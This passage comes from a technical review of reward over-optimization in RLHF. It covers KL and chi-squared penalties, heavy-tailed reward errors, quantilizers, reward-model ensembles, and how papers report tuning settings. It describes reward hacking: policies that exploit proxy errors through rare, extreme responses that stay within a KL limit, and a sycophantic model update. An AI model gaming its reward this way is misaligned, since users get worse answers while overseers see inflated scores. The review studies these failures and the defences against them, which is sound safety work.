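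The experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth in general than for the exact √(log M) form. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over this range. Every fit also had a free intercept and slope, so the experiments did not test the constants in the theory.

The experiments tested the height of the peak, while the advice about K concerns its location. The researchers plot gold reward against n for four dataset sizes, but they do not report where it peaked for each proxy or compare those locations with log(pM). Their sweep might not have reached the predicted location anyway, because it ended at about 8 nats. For 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 8 nats if p is 0.01 and 12.6 nats if p is 1.

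The theory may be more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. Suppose a team finds that best-of-n peaks at 3 nats with 20,000 comparisons, and then collects 100,000. Whatever p is, log(pM) grows by log 5, or 1.6 nats, and log(p·√(2M)) grows by half that, or 0.8 nats. The team could start looking for the new peak between 3.8 and 4.6 nats. The experiments did not test this use either. The new budget also would not carry over to PPO, which needs far more KL divergence for the same effect.

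### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a KL limit

The selection model assumes normally distributed rewards, which makes extreme values very rare. This assumption matters because a KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

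Their theorem applies when the proxy's scores on the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed. For any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target within the limit. Suppose the reference policy's average score is 0 and its chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. Another policy could raise that chance to 5/t and otherwise behave the same way, which would add at least 5 points to the average score. At t = 1,000, responses scoring above t would go from one in a billion to one in 200, yet the KL divergence would be only 0.07 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it would be 0.00014 nats.

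With a light tail, the policy needs more KL divergence to gain the same reward. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), the same change at t = 1,000 would require about 5 nats, and a larger t would not reduce that.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gives its usual answers 99.5% of the time, so its true quality may not improve. No value of β or K prevents this. The penalized objective has no maximum, because there is always another policy with more reward and less divergence.

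Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, the quality of the best penalized policy rises without limit as β approaches zero. Quality would then have no peak, and optimization would need no limit. If reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward may also make responses worse.

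When the size of the proxy's errors depends on a response's true quality, stricter selection by score can stop improving quality, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In one example, the proxy makes large random errors on responses of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. Almost every response with an extremely high score is then a middling one whose error happened to raise its score, so stricter selection cannot find the excellent ones.

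### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify.

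They also searched for token sequences that would maximize Starling's score. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used it in 1% of its answers would diverge from the reference by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. The search found no sequence that would raise the average score substantially with little divergence, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

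A team can repeat these tests on its own reward model without gold scores, but 16,000 samples provide little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000. That many may be enough for best-of-n when n is a few hundred. But reinforcement learning that moves a policy 20 nats from the reference policy can make a response common even if the reference policy gives it only once in 500 million tries. The tests also measure the tail of the score, while the theorem concerns the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues expect the two tails to match in practice but warn that future reward sources could have heavy-tailed errors.

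The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary run with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL, and they are more worried about runs that hold KL at a target. Once the reward is large, a policy trained that way can gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

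Bounding the score of every response prevents this failure, because a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed. The bound can distort the goal if the real stakes vary enormously, as they do for a stock-trading agent whose reward should reflect huge losses. Bounding only the average reward is not enough, because a policy near that bound has little left to gain except by reducing its KL, which pushes it toward rare, extreme exploits.

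### A penalty strength from a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = E[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1, with y drawn from π

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Chi-squared therefore penalizes a large increase in the probability of a rare response much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.07 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 25,000.

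The strength of the penalty depends on ρ, the correlation between proxy and gold reward on the reference policy's responses. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy,

gold gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

with each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. To see why, split the standardized proxy into a part that follows the gold reward and an error that is uncorrelated with it. The error has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average error by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The theorem subtracts this worst case from the proxy gain.

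Maximizing the right-hand side is the same as maximizing

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − ρ²)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the proxy scores. If σ is 1, then λ is 0.31 at a correlation of 0.95 and 0.71 at a correlation of 0.7. The theorem doesn't promise that tuning will help. But if the right-hand side ends up above zero, the gold reward has improved, and if a team can't get it above zero, it can keep the reference policy.

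The same theorem gives a limit for best-of-n, whose chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when no two responses tie. The table applies this limit to normally distributed proxy scores. The second column shows the probability, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, that the proxy would pick the better of two reference responses if both rewards were normally distributed.

| Correlation (ρ) | Accuracy on pairs | n with the best guarantee | Guaranteed gold gain, in standard deviations | Largest n with any guaranteed gain |
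|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 3 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 75% | 4 | 0.32 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5 | 0.45 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 9 | 0.71 | 57 |

These limits are cautious because they allow for the worst possible arrangement of errors. If errors were independent and normally distributed, gold reward would keep rising as n increases. A team with a 75% accurate reward model can treat 12 samples as safe under the limits' assumptions, but needs other evidence to decide whether 50 would be better.

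Among the numbers these theories require, ρ is one of the easiest to measure. It describes ordinary responses from the reference policy, so a few hundred with gold scores are enough to estimate it. With 500 responses and a true correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.016. HedgeTune, by contrast, needs gold scores for the rare responses that the proxy ranks highest, and Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an angle that depends on all possible responses. Random noise in human ratings lowers the measured correlation and makes the limit stricter, while a judge that shares the proxy's biases raises it and makes the limit too loose.

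Laidlaw and colleagues show that a team could instead bound ρ using the reward model's training error. If the mean squared error is a fraction ε of the variance in gold reward, ρ is at least 1 − ε. However, preference labels typically don't reveal this error, since they show which response was better but not by how much, as Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They prove a related bound, in which the gap between average proxy and gold reward is at most the root mean squared error times √(1 + χ²). With a root mean squared error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap could therefore be as large as 0.5 when χ² reaches 99.

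### How well the formula predicts the best penalty

In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty and ran each setting with five random seeds. Training without a penalty lowered the gold score from the reference policy's 16.37 to 9.16.

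| Coefficient | Gold score, chi-squared penalty | Gold score, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The largest coefficient in this sweep, 0.8, corresponds to σ, so the formula gives a λ of more than 0.25 for any correlation below about 0.95. The best chi-squared coefficient was 0.0008, hundreds of times smaller. At coefficients of 0.25 and above, the policies were slightly worse than the untuned reference, so using λ as the coefficient in this training loss would have made tuning useless. The comparison is rough because the training loss penalized chi-squared itself, while the formula is for its square root.

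The results support the choice of penalty more than they support the formula for its strength. The chi-squared penalty improved on the reference policy at five coefficients covering a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so at only two. At the best KL coefficient, one of the five runs fell to a 12% win rate against the reference policy. At the best chi-squared coefficient, all five runs had win rates between 52% and 54%, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

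Chi-squared is harder to estimate than KL, because a few responses with huge probability ratios can dominate the average. Laidlaw and colleagues dropped the most extreme 1% at each end when estimating it in their other experiments, such as traffic control and insulin dosing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases another training method on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

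### A sampling fraction from a tolerable cost

Some teams care less about average quality than about avoiding rare, harmful responses. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers for situations like this. The problem, according to MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), is that maximizing a score can have unintended results when the score omits something people care about. Its example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

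A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it behaves like the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. For any cost that is never negative, this means that

expected cost ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the reference policy

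The bound holds even if every harmful response is in the top fraction, and it covers kinds of harm nobody has thought to define. To choose q, a team divides the reference policy's expected harm by the expected harm it can tolerate. If one reference response in 1,000 does serious harm and the team can accept one in 50, then q = 0.05. The KL divergence is log(1/q), or 3.0 nats.

Best-of-20 stays within the same cap, since it makes no response more than 20 times as likely. With normally distributed scores, it raises the average score by 1.87 standard deviations, while a quantilizer at q = 0.05 raises it by 2.06. The quantilizer thus gets more reward for the same worst-case risk, but it needs more samples. For example, a system could approximate it by drawing 200 responses and choosing at random among the top 10, which takes ten times the compute of best-of-20.

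A team has to know the reference policy's expected cost, which it can estimate from ordinary responses before any tuning if the harm is common enough to observe. If reviewers find no harmful response among 3,000, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. If the team could tolerate a harm only once in a million responses, q = 0.05 would require a reference rate below one in 20 million, and confirming that would take about 60 million reviewed responses.

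The cap also has to apply to the whole task. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions at q = 0.05 could make a harmful sequence up to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely. Quantilizing complete sequences avoids this compounding, but the system then has to generate many attempts and choose among them.

### Ensembles that allow more optimization

Ensembles change the reward so that a team can optimize harder before quality falls, but they do not produce a limit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different random seeds. They tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

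Suppose five reward models all score one response at about 2.0. Four of them score a second response at 1.5, and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6.0. That one error gives the second response the higher mean, 2.4. Ranking by the lowest score puts the first response ahead, as does applying the variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, which lowers the second response's score to 0.78.

The researchers tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter policy mostly against 44-million-parameter proxies, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to simulate human disagreement. In best-of-n, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods showed no over-optimization up to n = 12,500, but using the mean score led to over-optimization with the noisy labels.

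At n = 12,500, the ensembles' gold reward was higher than the single-model average by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. These figures overstate the ensembles' practical advantage, because a team using a single model would choose a smaller n if its gold reward had already peaked.

With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimization but removed it only with a KL penalty. When labels were noisy, a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with little loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, β = 0.2, which held back the policy and noticeably lowered its final gold reward.

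The ensemble's own settings mattered less. Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well, and most reasonable weights on the variance worked. Teams can also easily measure the members' disagreement during training, without any gold scores. With noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimized the mean, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. A sharp rise is therefore a useful warning, though Coste and colleagues give no level at which a team should stop.

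A single reward model can also be trained to score responses pessimistically. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly find the responses that win best-of-n under the current reward model and train it to score them lower while still fitting the preference data. On Reddit summaries, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO with this reward model produced a good policy at a high KL without any KL penalty. Practitioners still have to decide how much weight to give the preference data, since too little would make the reward model undervalue good responses as well.

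### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues' reward models all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles generalized better when their members came from separate pretraining runs. Few teams can afford to pretrain several models for this purpose. Even separately pretrained ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because in some cases every member made similar mistakes.

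*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results. As an ensemble grows, its members' independent errors cancel, and the optimized policy converges to the best policy for their average reward. That average is the gold reward if the members are unbiased, but any bias they share remains in it, and the policy is then optimized for the biased reward.

An ensemble's effect on the safe limit depends on how much error its members share. Suppose a single reward model has a correlation of 0.75 with the gold reward, and its errors are unrelated to quality. If five such models had fully independent errors, their mean would have a correlation of 0.93, and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would fall from 0.66 to 0.37 of the proxy's standard deviation. If the models shared half of their error variance, the mean of five would have a correlation of only 0.83, and adding more models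 could not raise it above 0.85.

A variance penalty can't detect the shared part of the error, because the ensemble members agree on it. That part may also grow during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* sorts a policy's responses by whether they contain tokens that were out of place in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons for responses without such tokens, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, for responses with them. Responses with such tokens became more common as training continued, and the paper cautions that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on them.

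Their own method gives the lowest possible value to tokens that the preference data does not support. The limit therefore depends on what the preference data covers, while a KL penalty depends only on distance from the reference policy. But a language model gives almost every token some probability, so a team still needs a cutoff for what counts as supported.

To measure the errors that an ensemble's members share, a team needs gold scores for the tuned policy's responses. It can collect these scores only once tuning has begun, so it cannot calculate in advance how much extra optimization an ensemble will allow.

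## What published papers report and what they omit

No theory yet predicts a usable limit on optimization strength, so teams often start from another team's published settings. To make good use of a published β or n, they also need to know what else that team tried, how it chose the value and what it measured.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives one of the fuller accounts. The team tuned all three model sizes with β = 0.02 on 256,000 sampled responses, or 500 batches. They also tested other values of β, longer training, and several learning rates and batch sizes, comparing the results mostly by human ratings.

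Two papers from March 2025 describe much lighter searches. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) presents methods intended to make tuned models hold up on prompts unlike those in training. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train reward models from example answers, without human comparisons.

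| Work | Setting chosen | Alternatives tried | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | β = 0.02 | Values from 0 to 2 | Human ratings |
| Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT | n = 4, 16 or 64, depending on model size | Combinations of n and model size | A separate reward model, at equal compute |
| Ivison and colleagues | β = 0.05 or 0.0325, depending on the reward model | Four values | Eleven benchmarks |
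| Mandal and colleagues | β = 0.02 and 0.03 for PPO | A "minimal" search | Some improvement on a gold reward model |
| Zeng and colleagues | β = 0.05 for PPO; β = 0.1 and n = 32 for online DPO | A "minimal random" search | Mostly standard settings |
| Ono and colleagues | β from 0.005 to 0.1, depending on the model | Six values for two small models, none for larger ones | Win rate with a gold judge |
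| DeepSeek-R1 | 400 steps with a preference reward | No comparison of lengths | Signs of reward hacking in longer training |
| Olmo 3 | β = 5, with a different learning rate for each model | Learning rates and dataset sizes | Mainly reasoning benchmarks |
| Chang and colleagues, Rufus-Air | Iteration 29 | Other checkpoints from the same run | No rule given alongside the training curves |

These works probably disclose more than is typical, since most come with long appendices or open recipes and none is a system card from a closed laboratory.

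Even a detailed account can omit the KL divergence that the policy reached. Ono and colleagues plot gold reward against KL for their smallest policy, but InstructGPT's appendix on reinforcement learning settings gives only β and the length of training, not the KL. Readers know that people liked the responses at β = 0.02, but not whether the KL was 10 nats or 100. A team whose reward model has a different scale therefore can't adjust β to reach the same KL.

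Much of the evidence for InstructGPT's settings also comes from its smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters. On that model, Ouyang and colleagues found no benefit from training on more than 256,000 responses. When they doubled that number, scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks fell slightly below those of the original GPT-3. They also trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 256,000 responses, but limited resources allowed them to test only two learning rates for it.

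### Light searches and full sweeps

Mandal and colleagues give more weight in each batch to the examples on which the model does worst. A parameter, ρ, limits how far these weights can depart from equal weighting. For PPO, they chose values of β that gave some improvement on a gold reward model, and a learning rate at which the model learned something in the first steps. They used another team's reward model settings without tuning them.

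As with short DPO runs, early improvement can favor settings that look worse by the end of a longer run.

A fuller PPO search would have taken little time in this case. With the 2-billion-parameter model, each PPO run took about 10 minutes on eight H100 processors, so testing six values of β with three random seeds each would have taken about three hours, half the time needed to train one of the reward models. The DPO runs, which used β = 0.1, took longer, at about five hours each.

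Zeng and colleagues treat each example answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. They train a reward model on these pairs, tune the policy against it and repeat the process. Their theory uses a KL coefficient of 1, but their experiments use 0.05 and 0.1, which are closer to common practice.

A value of β borrowed from other work may not have its usual strength here. In the summarization experiment, the reward model learned to distinguish the summaries of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from those of a 1-billion-parameter model. If that is easier than predicting human choices between similar summaries, the scores will be further apart and the same β will restrain the policy less. The scale of the scores may also change between rounds, because each round has a new reward model.

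Following standard settings is reasonable when a paper's subject isn't optimization strength. It makes results easier to compare with earlier work and leaves less room to tune in favor of a new method. But if the new method changes how strong the optimization should be, the same β may not suit both it and the baseline.

Ono and colleagues reported much more. They published the six values of β they tried for ordinary reinforcement learning, the six they tried for the main setting of their own method, SignCert-PO, and the rule for choosing among them. SignCert-PO gives less weight to a response when a small change to the reward model would reverse the decision to encourage or discourage it.

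The paper's openness also reveals weaknesses in its comparison. The researchers chose settings by the gold judge's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high. They did not sweep β for the larger policies because they lacked the compute, but they mention no such exception for their own method's setting.

Two other judges also scored the same Pythia 1B policies. The new method's win rate was 60% with the original gold judge, 79% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 44% with Gemma 3 27B. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 21%, 29% and 13%. The ranking was the same with all three judges, but the win rates varied so much that comparing figures from different judges is of little use.

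### How an untuned baseline can mislead

A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one against. Suppose the baseline wins 50% of comparisons at its default β and would win 56% at its best β. A new method that wins 56% after careful tuning will appear 6 points better than the baseline at its default β, although the baseline would do equally well at its best β.

A fair comparison requires a good stopping point for the baseline as well as a tuned β. Ono and colleagues report results for Pythia 1B both at the end of training and at the best point during training.

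| Method | Win rate at the end | Best win rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 62.1% |

The new method leads ordinary reinforcement learning by 39 points at the end of training, but by only 6 at each method's best checkpoint. The larger gap matters to a team that can't evaluate quality during training, because the new method loses much less quality when a run goes on too long. A team that saves and tests checkpoints should expect a gap closer to 6 points.

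Zeng and colleagues compare their method with SPIN, which also learns from example answers but uses a DPO-style loss instead of a separate reward model. The starting model scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round, then fell to 3.29 after the second. Zeng and colleagues' method scored 6.33, then 6.60. Its lead is 3.3 points after two rounds, but only 0.4 comparing each method's better round. SPIN's drop could be due to a weakness in the method or to settings that were too aggressive for this model.

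A new method can also look better because it is tested at more settings than its baseline. Mandal and colleagues compared standard PPO with robust PPO at six values of ρ. On MT-Bench data, standard PPO scored 59.9, while robust PPO scored 61.6 at ρ = 0.1 and between 59.4 and 59.6 at the other five values. If all six settings were equally good, the highest score would still overstate true performance by about 1.3 standard errors on average (the winner's curse), so the result at ρ = 0.1 is weak evidence of a gain.

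The DPO results are more convincing because all six robust versions scored higher than standard DPO on the same data, which a lucky choice of ρ can't easily explain. A better-tuned β might still have narrowed the gap, since reweighting the examples also changes how strongly each one moves the policy.

The quality of the reward model can matter as much as any of these settings. Ono and colleagues repeated their Pythia 1B experiment with reward models trained on more comparisons, and retuned β for each one.

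| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | SignCert-PO, best of six settings |
|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 21% | 60% |
| About 580,000 | 63% | 68% |
| About 1.2 million | 55% | 78% |
| 2.3 million | 64% | 56% |

With five times as many comparisons, the baseline's win rate tripled and the new method lost most of its advantage. With the largest dataset, the baseline won. The exact order is uncertain because the last three rows appear to come from single runs and the researchers saw signs of overfitting in the reward models trained on the most data. But a paper that tested only one dataset size could have reported a large advantage for the new method, a small one, or a loss, depending on the size it used.

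### Reusing and rebuilding other teams' methods

Borrowed settings are more informative when the original code is public, because readers can see how the other team applied them. For PPO, Zeng and colleagues used the code and settings from *The N+ implementation details of RLHF with PPO*, a 2024 case study by Huang and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts. They also took example summaries from the study's public 6.9-billion-parameter policy and scored their own policies with its reward model. Another team can use the same materials to check whether a different β would have changed the result.

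Ono and colleagues found no public code for two of the methods they compared, so they wrote their own versions from the papers. One of these, the behavior-supported method, won 63% of comparisons when they used it to tune Qwen2.5 3B for summarization, while ordinary reinforcement learning won 90%. The method may work badly with this model, or the rebuilt version may differ from the original in some important detail, and the original code would help to settle which.

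Ono and colleagues' results for reward model ensembles conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, who reduced over-optimization by penalizing disagreement among the models. Tuning Pythia 1B with such an ensemble lowered its win rate from 16% to 6%, and using larger reward models did not help. The appendix gives the range of settings tried for the two rebuilt methods but not for the ensemble's disagreement penalty, so readers can't tell whether a stronger penalty would have worked.

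Missing details also make it hard to explain why the Pythia 1B baseline won only 21% of comparisons in this study but 62% in *Gradient Regularization*. The gap may come from the amount of preference data, since using about five times as many preference pairs raised the 21% win rate to 63%. To test this, a team would need to know how much data each study used for its reward model and the values of β.

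### Why papers leave settings out

Papers omit some results because nobody ran the experiments. A team that copies a default has no sweep to publish, and a team with a large model may only be able to afford a few runs, with human ratings adding to the cost. Practical limits can also determine a setting. Ouyang and colleagues found that updating on 32 responses at a time worked slightly better than updating on 64, but they used 64 because it made better use of their processors.

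Training in several stages makes it harder to test each choice. Rufus-Air went through eight stages, and each one changed the same parameters. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, took about 13 days on 64 machines. To measure how an early setting affects the final model, a team would have to repeat every later stage.

Measuring a setting only at the end of its own stage takes much less compute, but later stages can change the result. Rufus-Air solved 67.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified after its coding-agent stage and 65.6% after the two later stages. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full comparisons. They also complain that published accounts of post-training often "read more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe".

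Companies that sell their models have another reason to say little, because a detailed recipe could save competitors months of work. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, include no reward weights or KL coefficient. But a company could reveal which held-out measures it used and how it chose among checkpoints without giving away its data or training settings. Outsiders couldn't repeat the training, but they could judge whether the company had a sensible way to notice over-optimization.

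### What a paper should state

For readers to judge or repeat a choice of optimization strength, a paper should include:

- **The setting and exactly how it works.** For β, this means giving the reference policy, the KL estimate and whether the penalty enters the reward or the loss. In most of their runs, Ouyang and colleagues measured drift from a fine-tuned model, but they used the original GPT-3 as the reference when testing whether a high β could protect benchmark scores. The same β can therefore restrain different changes.
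- **The reward model's data and the scale of its scores.** More data can move the peak, and the effect of β depends on the scale. The zero point can matter too. Rufus-Air's length penalty lowers positive scores but leaves negative ones alone, so adding a constant to every score would change which long responses it affects.
- **The amount of training.** The number of steps is not enough without the batch size, the learning rate and the number of updates per batch.
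- **The KL divergence reached and the typical response length.** Together they show how far the policy moved, which β alone does not.
- **Every value tried, with the number of seeds.** Readers can then see whether the chosen value lies at the edge of the range, and whether its lead is larger than the variation between runs.
- **The selection rule and the held-out measure.** This includes naming the judge and saying whether the final scores come from the prompts used to choose the setting. Without this, readers can't tell how much of the reported gain comes from selection or from a bias that the judge shares with the reward.
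- **Final and best scores for every method, with the size of each search.** These show whether a new method reaches a higher peak, declines more slowly after it, or simply had more tuning.
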